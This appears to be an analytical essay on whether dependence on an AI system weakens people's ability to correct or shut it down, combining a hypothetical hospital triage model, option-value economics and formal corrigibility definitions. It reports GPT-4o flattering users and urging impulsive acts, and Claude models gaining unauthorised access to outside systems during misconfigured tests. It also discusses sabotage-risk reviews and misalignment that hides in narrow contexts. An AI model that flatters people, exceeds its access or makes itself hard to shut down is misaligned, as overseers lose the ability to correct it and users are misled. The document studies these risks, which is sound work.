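The main objection to this argument is that people may depend on the function without depending on the faulty version. The city needs triage, but not from this faulty model. If the developer can supply a repaired version in a few weeks, or a rival can supply another system, the hospitals never have to go back to nurses and spreadsheets. People often replace software without keeping a paper version in reserve.

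The formula can take this into account. Suppose the hospitals must switch the faulty system off to correct it, and a sound version arrives after a fraction r of the year. They spend that fraction at −D and the rest at b. Compared with a full year of the working system, they lose r(b + D), so they correct the fault once

h > r(b + D).

If r is 0.1 years, a little over five weeks, the threshold in year five falls from 40 to 4. The dependent city then corrects a fault that causes a loss of 25 units a year, and most smaller faults too.

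| Time until a sound version arrives | Threshold in year one | Threshold in year five | Yearly worth of the old arrangement, at a 10% chance of a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the year | 1 | 4 | 0.29 |
| Half the year | 5 | 20 | 1.19 |
| The whole year | 10 | 40 | 1.75 |

Quick replacement reduces the value of the old arrangement by more than four fifths. The reduction is even greater if the developer can prepare the repair while the faulty version keeps running, because the hospitals can then correct even a tiny fault with almost no loss. They need the reserve only for faults too serious to leave running until the repair is ready. During that wait, their threshold for switching off is again 40 units a year. Many faults in commercial software can probably be repaired this way, and for them the objection succeeds.

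Correction fails if no sound version of the system exists. The developer may not know what causes the fault, or may be unable to remove it without causing another. Gans describes how this can happen to a whole industry. In his account, market pressure and scientists' incentives push developers to beat established benchmarks, so they concentrate on a few designs. By the time the harms emerge, those designs are so far ahead that regulators have no workable alternative to promote. He cites nuclear power, where early choices followed military criteria instead of safety or efficiency. He recommends public funding for designs that are not yet dominant.

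Going back to an older version may not solve this, because the older version may have the same fault. Conitzer discusses a proposal to give advanced AI the goal of shutting itself down, as a safety valve, and imagines that people become extremely dependent on such a system before it finds a way to do so. He writes that they could perhaps return to a slightly less capable system if the damage from the shutdown were not too immediate. But if a change in the world, such as a widely publicised discovery, had caused the shutdown, the earlier systems might now be able to shut down too. The same could happen with a fault in triage. If a new disease presents in a way that none of the training data covered, last year's model will misjudge it as badly as the current one.

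Switching to a rival system does not help if it has the same fault, which may happen if both systems run on the same underlying model or their developers used similar data and tests. Suppose a fault has a one-in-five chance of affecting every available version for the whole year, and is otherwise repaired within a tenth of the year. The old arrangement is then worth 0.58 units a year, twice as much as when every fault is repaired quickly. How well a second supplier can substitute for trained nurses therefore depends heavily on how different its system is from the first supplier's.

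The objection also assumes that someone notices the fault. If nobody in the hospitals can tell good triage from bad without asking the system, a sound replacement could go unused for years while the faulty system runs at an average value of −20. Suppose that practising nurses would always spot a fault, and that without them nobody would. If a repair is available in a tenth of the year, keeping them is worth 2.9 units a year at a 10% chance of a fault, about ten times the figure in the table. Quick repair makes the nurses' ability to recognise bad triage more valuable, and their ability to run the wards less so. A city that trusts its supplier to fix faults promptly could give up most of its reserve, but it should be reluctant to lose the people who can recognise a fault.

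### Option value

Economists have studied a similar problem in decisions about wild land since the 1970s. People can flood an untouched valley for a reservoir later, but they cannot restore it once it is flooded. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that if people expect to learn more about what the valley is worth, they should count an extra benefit in favour of leaving it alone for now. Henry published a similar result in the same year. The benefit exists even for people who do not dislike risk, because preserving the valley lets them act on what they learn.

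The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that advises governments on economic policy, defines this "quasi-option value" as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It requires uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn. The hospital example shows why the opportunity to learn matters. If a fault has a 10% chance of occurring and would do 30 units of harm on average, but the board will never find out whether one has occurred, the system is worth 7 units a year on average. The board therefore never switches it off, so the old arrangement is worthless as a remedy for faults. If the board can learn about faults, learning is worth 2.08 units a year to a city with the old arrangement and 0.33 to a city without it. The difference of 1.75 units is the value of the old arrangement.

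Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, explains why economists have two names for such quantities. Quasi-option value is the value of learning, given that one preserves, which here is 2.08. Option value, in Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's investment theory, is the net value of preserving when one expects to learn, which corresponds to the 1.75. The 1.75 is the useful number for the board deciding whether to close the rota office.

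The analogy with wild land is weak in one respect, because people learn about AI systems largely by using them, so a city that waits may learn little. Hanemann (1985) emphasises in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher assumed information arrives with time, whether or not anyone develops the land. But the city can adopt the system, and learn from it, without retiring its nurses. Retiring them produces no information and may reduce what the city learns, since they are the people most likely to notice a fault. Arrow and Fisher's assumption therefore fits the decision to retire the nurses fairly well, though not the decision to adopt the system.

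Gans's model connects the two decisions, because being able to reverse adoption can justify taking a bigger chance on a new system. A planner chooses how widely to adopt AI in each of two periods, and wider adoption in the first makes it likelier that any harm appears before the second. When the planner can reverse the adoption, this chance to learn is a reason to adopt faster. When the planner cannot, an optimistic planner becomes more cautious, though a pessimistic one may still adopt a little in order to learn. The hospital figures can illustrate this with a fault that would cost 40 units a year, would certainly appear in the first year, and could not be repaired within two. If the city can return to its old arrangement, adopting is worthwhile over two years as long as the chance of the fault is below 40%. If it cannot return, the limit is 25%, the same as if it learned nothing.

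Slower adoption is better in models that put more weight on learning with time. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, find that gradual adoption is best when society can learn about a technology's risks over time. Koh and Sanguanmoo allow for learning both through use and through waiting, and propose a cap on how fast firms may scale a technology up, which regulators adjust as information comes in. They argue that restraint now preserves the option of halting later. They assume that nobody can scale the technology back down, so regulators can control only how fast it grows. A city that keeps its nurses can more easily scale back its use of the technology, so it has less need to go slowly.

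For a single organisation, a pilot can serve both purposes. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) models firms that choose between deploying an AI system, piloting it and waiting, and finds that a pilot can teach a firm about its own use of the technology while leaving the later choice open. The firms in the model worry less about faults than about committing to a system that better ones will soon overtake, but the city could copy them by running the triage system in half its hospitals. The paper also repeats a warning from earlier research that a sequence of decisions is an option only if the holder has a credible right to act later and faces a real decision about whether to use it. A manual procedure that the board would never dare to use meets neither condition.

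### What the calculation leaves out

Comparing outcomes one year at a time overstates how hard it is for a dependent city to correct a fault. A board that expected a fault to last ten years could switch the system off, accept two years at −30 while it trained new nurses, and then run the hospitals at 0 for the remaining eight. This is better than keeping the system if the fault does more than 16 units of harm a year, so a patient board would correct many faults that it would tolerate under the yearly threshold of 40. The board would need to know that two years were enough, which is doubtful if skills return slowly once nobody has them, and it would need to stay in office through the two bad years.

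The calculation assumes that the board learns about a fault at once and stops the harm by switching the system off. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that interrupting a system may prevent further damage without undoing the effects that have already spread. Patients whom the system misdirected in March stay harmed even if the board acts in April. The city suffers these losses whether or not it has a reserve, so they make faults worse without making the reserve more valuable, unless the reserve helps people notice faults sooner. Barrett and colleagues, drawing on the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, describe organisations that grow complacent because nothing has gone wrong yet. The hospitals could therefore become slower to find faults over the same years that they lose the means to correct them.

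For any known harm above 40 units, the board switches the system off in either year, and losing the old arrangement leaves it exactly 30 units worse off, however large the harm. In this model, dependence does not stop people from responding to an obvious disaster, as long as going without the system is less disastrous. The conclusion changes if D is enormous. For example, a society that could not distribute food without an AI system might rationally put up with almost anything the system did.

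A city can also switch off only part of a system. If the fault affects only elderly patients, a few nurses could triage them by hand while the system handles everyone else, and the loss would be much smaller than if the city withdrew the whole system. However, averages may be a poor guide when the losses are deaths, and a city that especially wants to avoid its worst years should value the reserve above 1.75.

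Finally, the 1.75 units are only what the alternative is worth to the city that pays for it, and others may benefit too. A neighbouring city in trouble could borrow its nurses, and anyone who uses the same system gains if those nurses spot a fault. *Predictive Assistance and the Temporal Dynamics of Exploratory Compression* (2026) models this problem mathematically. In the model, adopters of AI care somewhat about keeping people who can diagnose unfamiliar problems, but less than society does, because part of the benefit goes to others. If AI use wears that ability away, adopters choose more AI than would be best for everyone. This result follows from the model's assumptions and does not show how large the excess is. But it means each city could correctly calculate that its own reserve costs slightly more than it is worth to that city, and close it, even if the reserves together were worth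 more than they cost.

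## Evidence on late-found faults and on the difficulty of going without AI

The argument assumes that serious faults surface after people have adopted a system, that people hesitate to withdraw a system they have come to need, and that their skills for doing the work without it fade. Real cases can test these assumptions, but they cannot replace the invented figures in the hospital example, because no city yet runs its hospitals on one AI system. The first assumption has the best support.

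### Faults that surfaced after adoption

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) examined a commercial program that American health systems used to pick out patients for extra care. Programs of this kind were applied to roughly 200 million people a year. The program's makers used the predicted cost of a patient's care as a stand-in for how ill the patient was. Health systems spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the program rated Black patients as healthier than they were. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that correcting this would raise the share of Black patients among those selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. The program predicted costs accurately, so checking its predictions against actual costs would not have revealed the fault.

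The second case is a system that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software company Epic had supplied it to hundreds of hospitals. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) checked the system against the records of about 38,000 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found it much less accurate than Epic's own figures indicated. At the alert level studied, it missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis, although it raised alerts for 18% of all patients.

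Both programs are far simpler than a chatbot, and few people would describe either as having aims. But hospitals had relied on each program for years before outside researchers with access to patient records reported its fault.

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and made it noticeably more sycophantic, a fault that came to light within days. The new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company did not catch this before launch. Its standard tests looked good, and users in small trials seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, and it trusted the measurements it had over the testers and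 released the update. The Decoder (2025) reports that one cause the company gave was putting too much weight on users' immediate "thumbs up" ratings in training.

Other faults take longer to find, even when the developer is looking. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions on which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems during security tests. Claude had been told it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the tests were misconfigured and the connection was live. Anthropic identified three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts, and disclosed them on 30 July. The fourth happened in January, but the search had missed some transcripts, and staff didn't find it until August, about seven months later, while assembling material for METR, an organisation that evaluates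 AI models. A later scan of roughly 481 million transcripts found no others as severe. The models were running without the safeguards that ship with released versions, so ordinary users did not encounter this behaviour.

The January incident involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. In February, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) noted some low-severity misaligned behaviour in Opus 4.6 that Anthropic's own assessment had missed, and said there might be more. In a second version in March, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of sabotage was very low but not negligible. Neither version could account for the January incident, because nobody had found it yet.

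Safeguards can also fail unnoticed. According to a blogger's guide to Anthropic's latest assessment, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company took eleven months to notice a gap in the classifiers, or automatic filters, that it uses against chemical and biological misuse. The guide also reports that Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

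Jurkovic and colleagues at METR reviewed that rating in October 2026. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low as of July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of the safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly lightweight and relied only on the company's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but redacted nothing, and METR says none of its conclusions changed.

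This offers limited reassurance to anyone deciding whether to depend on an AI system. A system that is safe because it cannot do much harm becomes less safe as it improves, and people are likely to give it more work as it improves.

Developers also have reason to expect faults that appear only in unfamiliar conditions. Lindsey (2026), who studies what happens inside models (interpretability) at Anthropic, writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He is explaining his team's choice of research and doesn't estimate how often training fails to carry over. He also expects a model's answers and written reasoning to reveal fewer problems in future, because capable models do more of their thinking without writing it down. His example is Claude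 Mythos 5.2, which is much better at this than earlier Claude models. In its risk report, Anthropic similarly lists as a limitation that misalignment confined to certain contexts may be harder to find, and more harmful, than it expects.

None of these cases provides a yearly rate that could replace the invented 10%, because people hear only about the faults that someone found, and a company that publishes its mistakes will seem to make more of them. The delays before the faults came to light are more informative. A fault that surfaces in three days poses no threat to a city whose trained nurses take five years to retire. The two hospital programs come closest to the delays the argument needs, because hospitals used them for years before anyone published the faults.

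### Attempts to withdraw a system

Some organisations have withdrawn an AI system with little trouble. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson et al., 2021) describes how the University of Michigan's hospital switched off its sepsis alerts in April 2020, after the pandemic had changed its mix of patients and the system was raising too many false alarms. Doctors and nurses had never stopped looking for sepsis themselves, so the hospital could return to its old way of working, as the imaginary city could in year one.

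OpenAI also acted quickly in April 2025. It began rolling back the GPT-4o update on 28 April, three days after releasing it. On 29 April its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the rollback was complete for free users and would soon reach paying ones (Neowin, *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*). Goldman (2025) dates the announcement that it was finished to 30 April. Because OpenAI had the earlier version ready, none of ChatGPT's roughly 500 million users had to go without it. In the formula for replacing a faulty version, the fraction of the year spent without a sound one was almost zero, so even a mild fault was worth correcting. The update was also so new that few people could have grown used to it.

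It was much harder to take GPT-4o away altogether. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu. Many users protested, some because they felt they had lost a companion. Within about a day Altman promised to restore the model for paying subscribers, and within a week it was back on their menu. OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after two weeks' notice. By OpenAI's count, only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day by then, but some of them protested again.

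OpenAI did not say it was removing GPT-4o in August to correct a fault, so the protesters were not knowingly defending a faulty system. But they missed, in part, the model's warmth and readiness to agree, which is close to what OpenAI had called a fault in April. By the time OpenAI finally retired the model, several lawsuits alleged that it had encouraged delusions or suicidal thinking in vulnerable users. The episode shows that customers can get a company to reverse a withdrawal within days, even when the company has a replacement ready.

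Most of the protesters could have used GPT-5 or a rival chatbot for their work, but neither could replace GPT-4o for those who wanted its company, because they valued that particular model. Their loss was real, and probably severe for some of them. The hospital board faces a different obstacle in year five, because patients would die if the system were off. A company could overcome attachment by giving people notice and waiting, as OpenAI eventually did, but waiting would help the board only if someone used the time to train nurses.

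On 31 March 2023 the Italian data protection authority acted against ChatGPT over its handling of personal data and its lack of age checks. OpenAI blocked the service in Italy and restored it on 28 April, after making changes. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, used records from the code-sharing site GitHub to compare the output of programmers in Italy with that of programmers in other European countries. Italian output fell by around half in the first two working days after the block and then recovered.

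The fall was brief, but it is the kind of loss we would expect if the argument is right. ChatGPT was only four months old, so Italian programmers presumably still knew how to work without it. Some of them also bypassed the block, since the use of tools for doing so rose, so the recovery is a poor measure of how well people managed without ChatGPT. The regulator obtained its changes in four weeks, which might have been harder if Italian hospitals had relied on the same service.

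On 27 February 2026, after a dispute over the terms on which the American military could use Claude, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. He allowed six months for agencies that used them more heavily, such as the Department of War. Shortly before, the Pentagon had asked two large contractors to assess how far they relied on Claude. A federal judge suspended the order with a preliminary injunction on 26 March, less than a month into the phase-out. Officials set the six months in advance, so the figure does not show how long replacing Claude would have taken. The order also arose from a contract dispute, not from an attempt to stop a fault from doing harm.

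Even so, the allowance gives a sense of scale, since a government that wanted a supplier gone thought it reasonable to keep using its product for half a year. Suppose the hospitals also needed six months to change suppliers, and their system had the fault that does 25 units of harm a year. If they switched it off at once in year five, they would lose 20 units over those six months. If they kept it running, the fault would do 12.5 units of harm to patients, so the board would keep it running until the new system arrived.

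Convenience is a further reason people resist giving up AI. METR encountered this when it tried to measure how much AI speeds up experienced programmers by randomly forbidding AI on some of the tasks they already planned to do. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026), METR reported that more programmers than before declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. These refusals made the results hard to interpret, since the missing tasks were probably the ones AI helped with most.

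These programmers could still write code by hand. The pay had also fallen, from $150 an hour in METR's 2025 study to $50, which may account for some of the refusals. People can misjudge what AI does for them. In the 2025 study, 16 programmers working on 246 tasks took 19% longer when they were allowed to use AI but believed it had made them about 20% faster. METR thought the tools had probably improved enough by 2026 to speed people up. But if a hospital board asked its staff how badly they would miss the triage system, the staff could still overestimate or underestimate it.

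Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used AI models to rate 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025 for "reliance and dependency", among other things. They counted dependency as severe when the user could not function without the AI, for instance because they wrote that they could not get through the day without it. More than one in 10,000 conversations were severe cases. If people hold 100 million chatbot conversations a day, an illustrative figure from the paper, that would be over 10,000 severe cases daily. Sharma and colleagues rated emotional attachment separately, which is useful here because the protests over GPT-4o mixed it with dependency.

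Sharma and colleagues mainly looked for conversations that might leave people with false beliefs, or lead them to hand their moral judgements to the AI or act against their own values. A severe risk of false beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations. Signs that the user had adopted a false belief or acted on one appeared in 0.048%, and signs that the user had acted against their own values appeared in 0.018%. The researchers regard the last two figures as lower bounds, since a person who regrets taking the AI's advice may never return to mention it. All these risks were more common when the user depended more on the AI, though the study cannot show which caused which. About 8% of conversations about relationships carried at least a moderate risk, compared with fewer than 1% of those about software.

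In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, users gave a thumbs-up more often to those with a moderate or severe risk than to conversations in general. Ratings of this kind had already misled OpenAI in April 2025. Faults that users like are harder to discover because users don't complain about them, and a developer may have to remove them against users' wishes.

The study is a limited measure of dependence. The raters saw one conversation at a time, so they could not check whether a person who claimed to need the AI really had no alternative. They would also miss anyone who depends on it completely but never says so. The study did not cover the hospitals' kind of dependence, which belongs to an organisation and would not show up in anyone's chat.

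Nobody has yet had to withdraw a seriously misaligned system from a society that could not manage without it. In the cases so far, the fault was limited or there was none, and nearly everyone affected had an alternative. These cases support the modest claims that people resist losing a system they are used to and that correction is much easier when a replacement is ready. The claim that a dependent society would knowingly tolerate a dangerous fault still rests on reasoning about what it would lose by giving up the system.

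### Whether the old skills fade

Sharma and colleagues do not count the loss of a skill as harmful in itself, as when someone with satellite navigation can no longer navigate by the stars. This choice is reasonable for their purpose, but the withdrawal loss depends on how well that person can navigate when the satellites fail.

The best-known study of whether people do worse without AI after working with it is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025). It used records from four Polish centres that introduced AI at the end of 2021 to help doctors spot growths during colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. After that, the doctors did some examinations with AI and some without. The researchers compared the examinations without AI in the three months before its introduction with those in the three months after. Doctors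 found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for differences such as patients' age and sex.

This study comes unusually close to measuring a withdrawal loss, because it compares doctors' unaided work before and after they adopted AI. If the result is taken at face value, the doctors kept about four fifths of their old detection rate. The drop would be serious for the patients whose growths they missed, but it is much smaller than the collapse in the hospital example.

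The researchers did not assign AI to some centres and withhold it from others, so anything else that changed that winter could have lowered the detection rate. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, pointed out that the number of colonoscopies, including those with AI, rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Busier doctors may have been more tired or hurried. Doctors found adenomas in about 25% of the examinations with AI, which is also below the rate before AI arrived, although randomised trials have usually found that AI raises detection. This could be because the second period was harder for everyone, or because the doctors did lose skill and AI only partly made up for it.

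Three months is also a short time for very experienced doctors to forget how to recognise a growth. They may instead have got used to a machine highlighting suspicious spots and looked less carefully when it was off. That habit might disappear within weeks of removing the system, but a lost skill could take much longer to return. The study did not follow the doctors through a long period without AI, so the hospital board cannot learn from it how long the bad period would last.

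Research on airline pilots gives some idea of which skills fade first. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner and colleagues had 16 pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots' instrument scanning and manual control were mostly intact, even if they seldom practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that automation usually did for them, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position, deciding on the next step and recognising when an instrument had failed. The sample is small, and the researchers had no record of how well these pilots flew before they used automation. If triage is similar, though, nurses might still be able to run a waiting room after they had become poor at noticing the system's errors, which is the more valuable skill when repairs are quick.

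People who are still learning a skill face a different problem, because they may never acquire it. Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, ran a randomised trial with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Some students practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot and solved 48% more practice problems correctly than students without one. When the researchers took the chatbot away for an exam, they scored 17% worse than students who had never had it. Others used a version that gave hints designed by teachers without giving the answers. They did even better in practice, and their exam scores were about the same as those of students without AI.

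Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, found a similar effect among adults. They asked 52 programmers, most of them early in their careers, to complete a task with a programming library that was new to them. Those with an AI assistant finished only slightly faster and averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those without one. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. Programmers who asked the assistant for explanations did better than those who had it write the code. The quiz came straight after a short task, so it doesn't measure the effect of a year of such work.

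At least one set of experiments suggests the opposite. In *Learning not cheating*, Lira and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned people to practise writing cover letters with or without an AI tool, then tested everyone without it. Those who had practised with AI wrote better letters despite having put in less effort, and they were still ahead the next day. Seeing a good letter written by AI helped about as much, so the people who practised with AI probably learned from its example. Cover letters are easy to imitate, though, and it is less clear that a nurse could learn triage by reading queues the system had already sorted.

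The studies of learners give the city more cause for concern than the colonoscopy study does. Experienced nurses will retire, even if they forget nothing. If their successors learn the work with a system that supplies the answers, the hospitals could lose the old skill within a generation of staff without any individual getting worse at the job. A hospital that tested only its senior nurses would not detect this loss in advance.

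## Whether corrigibility requires people to keep alternatives

A hospital that has lost its trained nurses may depend on an AI system that shuts down as soon as anyone asks. This system is fully corrigible under some definitions, because it never resists correction, but not under others, because correcting it would do the hospital too much harm. The definitions disagree mainly because they compare shutdown with different things.

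### The criteria of 2015

Nate Soares and three colleagues brought the word into AI safety with *Corrigibility* (2015), and Carey and Everitt quote the paper's four criteria. A corrigible system must at least tolerate, and preferably assist, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It must not try to manipulate or deceive them. It should tend to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons when they break, or at least report that they have broken. It must also protect the programmers' "ability to correct or shut down the system", including when it modifies itself or creates new subsystems.

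The word "ability" in the fourth criterion could mean only that the switch works, or also that people can accept the consequences of using it. In year five the hospitals' switch still works, but the board can't accept the consequences of pressing it. The triage system therefore meets the criterion in both year one and year five under the first reading, but only in year one under the second.

The wording of the criterion favours the reading that corrigibility requires only a working off switch, not that people keep alternatives to the system. Soares and colleagues explain that a corrigible system should create new agents only if those agents are also corrigible, which guards against a system that hands its work to an agent that won't shut down and then shuts down itself. They also refer to the programmers' ability to shut the system down, and the programmers may not be the people who depend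 on it. For example, the supplier's engineers could turn off the triage system from another country and lose only a customer.

The purpose of the criterion favours a switch that people could reasonably use. They want to be able to shut a system down so that they can stop it doing harm, and a switch that no sensible board would press does not help with that. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) avoids the difficulty by specifying that a corrigible system will not work against its operators' attempts to shut it down "when safe shutdown procedures are already designed and ready to execute". This requirement applies only if people already have a safe way to stop, so it does not apply to the hospitals if they have none.

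### Obedience, vigilance and caution

Carey and Everitt replace the informal criteria with a mathematical model. In it, a system acts, people decide whether to ask it to shut down, the system responds, and it then either shuts down or keeps running. The system's early actions can affect both what people ask for and how well they would manage without it. The model includes only one request, but Carey and Everitt treat it as a snapshot of a longer relationship, in which the first stage covers everything the system has done so far. In the hospital example, that stage would be the five years of triage.

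Let H = 0 mean that people ask for shutdown, and S = 0 that the system shuts down, along with any other agents it has created. U is the value of the outcome to people. A system is obedient if

P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1.

In the model, do(H = 0) sets the request to "shut down", whether or not people would ever have made it. An obedient system must therefore shut down with certainty even when it had no reason to expect the request.

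Vigilance concerns the people. Let I be what they know when they decide, and U<sub>off</sub> the value of the outcome if the system is off. People are vigilant if

E[U | I] < E[U<sub>off</sub> | I] implies H = 0.

People are vigilant if they ask for shutdown whenever they expect it to be better than letting the system run. They may also ask at other times, so a board that knows nothing about its system can be vigilant by always asking. Better information lets people be vigilant with fewer requests. Dependence makes this information more valuable because it makes a needless shutdown more harmful.

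In the model the system must ensure that people are vigilant, so it cannot escape shutdown by hiding a fault from them. But it could still escape by making itself indispensable. If shutdown would do enough damage, vigilant people will not ask for it. Carey and Everitt close this loophole with a third condition, caution:

E[U<sub>off</sub>] ≥ 0.

Zero is a neutral level of value, and whoever applies the model chooses where to set it. In the hospital example, zero is the value of the old arrangement. In year five, a vigilant board does not ask for shutdown over the fault that does 25 units of harm a year, because switching the system off would be worse. The system has not disobeyed or deceived anyone, and it fails only on caution.

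Carey and Everitt call a system "shutdown instructable" if it is obedient, ensures vigilance and is cautious, and they prove that the expected outcome is then at least neutral. People ask for shutdown whenever they expect it to be better, and the system complies. If they let the system run, they expect to do at least as well as they would with it off. So E[U] is at least E[U<sub>off</sub>], which is at least zero because the system is cautious.

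Without caution, the last step of the proof fails. The proof then shows only that people do at least as well as they would by switching the system off, which is a weak guarantee if switching it off would be a disaster.

Carey and Everitt also study systems that shut themselves down without instructions whenever people's information implies that this would be better. This "shutdown alignment" resembles the kind of alignment people have in mind when they say dependence is harmless as long as interests match. Here too, the proof of a neutral or better outcome requires the system to be cautious. With the same 25-unit fault, a shutdown-aligned triage system would correctly stay on in year five, and the city would still be 15 units a year below where it started.

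The guarantee holds in only one direction, because an arrangement can be good for people without being cautious. With a 10% chance of a fault, the fully dependent city still averages about 7.3 units a year, well above zero. A rule that allowed only cautious systems would forbid this arrangement, even if the city could not afford to keep its nurses and its only other option was to do without the system. Caution is better understood as protection for people in the bad cases than as a test of whether to adopt a system.

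### How an indispensable system passes

A more general reason people may want a corrigible system is that they might change their minds. Alexander Turner proposed in 2020 that what they really want is non-obstruction, meaning that the system does not get in their way whichever of a range of goals they turn out to have. Michael Dennis suggested in a comment that corrigibility might be the only way to achieve this. Carey and Everitt formalized both suggestions.

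Their version uses a list of goals that people might have and how people would behave if they had each one. The system is non-obstructive if E[U] is at least E[U<sub>off</sub>] for every goal on the list. Suppose the city's residents stop caring about short waits and want to see the same doctor each time, and that the running system is worth −5 to people with this goal. In year one, shutdown is worth 0, so the board switches the system off and gets 0. In year five, shutdown is worth −30, so the board keeps the system on and gets −5. The system passes in both years because the board's result is at least as good as the value of shutdown.

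Carey and Everitt prove in Theorem 14 that a system is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if it is non-obstructive for every change of goals that leaves people as vigilant as before. One half of the proof works like the proof above. Obedience does not depend on what people want, and by assumption they stay as vigilant after the change, so they still do at least as well as they would with the system off. The other half shows that if a system sometimes disobeys or lets people's vigilance lapse, one can construct a goal for which that failure is so harmful that people would have done better with the system off.

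The theorem largely supports Dennis, but caution is not part of it. Carey and Everitt point out that an indispensable system can therefore be non-obstructive. Growing dependence even makes the system look better on this test. In year one, the residents who want the same doctor do exactly as well as they would under shutdown. In year five, they do 25 units better than they would under shutdown, but only because shutdown has become much worse.

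### Which baseline to use

A fault that does 30 units of harm a year shows how much depends on the comparison.

| | Year one | Year five |
|---|---|---|
| System running with the fault | −20 | −20 |
| System switched off now | 0 | −30 |
| System never adopted | 0 | 0 |
| What a vigilant board gets | 0 (switches off) | −20 (keeps running) |
| At least as good as switching off now? | Yes | Yes |
| At least as good as never adopting? | Yes | No |

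Carey and Everitt's version of non-obstruction compares the outcome with switching the system off now, so the system passes in year five. Turner's original definition compares turning the system on with never turning it on. The system fails that test, because the city is 20 units a year worse off than if it had never bought the system. A board deciding what to do now should use Carey and Everitt's comparison, because it can no longer choose never to have adopted the system. Someone judging whether the system has left the city in a bad position should use Turner's.

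The verdict also depends on when someone makes the comparison. Before any fault appears, the dependent city still expects to do better than if it had never adopted the system. So if people judge by averages and the only goal on the list is the one the system serves well, even the never-adopted baseline does not rule out dependence in advance. The baseline rules out more when the list includes more goals. For example, a system that cuts waiting times might be better than the old arrangement for residents who want short waits but worse for residents who want a familiar doctor.

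The never-adopted baseline becomes harder to estimate over time, which is a serious objection to using it. In year one, city officials have a good idea of how their hospitals would be doing without the system, because they remember the previous year. After five years they have to guess, because much else could have changed without the system. Some nurses would have retired anyway. The city might have bought a competitor's system in year two, which might have been worse. If every neighbouring city had adopted AI, a city that refused might have struggled to recruit staff. After thirty years, the comparison would be with a world nobody has seen, and people could defend almost any verdict by imagining that world as bleak enough.

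Turner responded by limiting the comparison to a reasonable period, such as a year. This keeps the guesswork manageable, but a one-year comparison made at adoption would miss dependence that builds up over five years. The hospitals' system would pass in its first year, while the nurses were still there.

Caution can avoid the guesswork because its zero point can be a fixed standard. The city could record its waiting times and death rates for the last year before adoption, and later ask whether the hospitals could match them with the system off. That question is still difficult, but it doesn't require guessing what the hospitals might otherwise have been like. A fixed standard can go out of date, though. If medicine improves greatly over twenty years, hospitals that could only match the old death rates might seem unacceptably bad.

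Anyone who uses a fixed standard must also choose the period it covers. Suppose the system ran well for five years, at 10 units a year, before the fault appeared. If U adds up everything since adoption, the city has accumulated 50 units. Switching off and spending one year at −30 would leave a total of +20, so the system would count as cautious, but a second such year would bring the total to −10, and it would not. If U covers only the years ahead, the system doesn't count as cautious in either case. The forward-looking version is better for deciding whether people can bear the consequences of correcting the system, because short waits in past years don't help patients who arrive after the switch-off.

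### Hard cases for caution

A patient on a ventilator will die if someone switches it off, but he would also have died without it. If the baseline is what would have happened without the ventilator, switching it off leaves him no worse off, so the ventilator meets the standard of caution. If the baseline is his condition an hour before he went on the machine, when he was still alive, it fails. That verdict seems wrong, since the illness, not the ventilator, made him dependent. So a baseline fixed at the moment of adoption works for the hospitals, where the old arrangement could have continued, but not for someone whose situation was about to get much worse.

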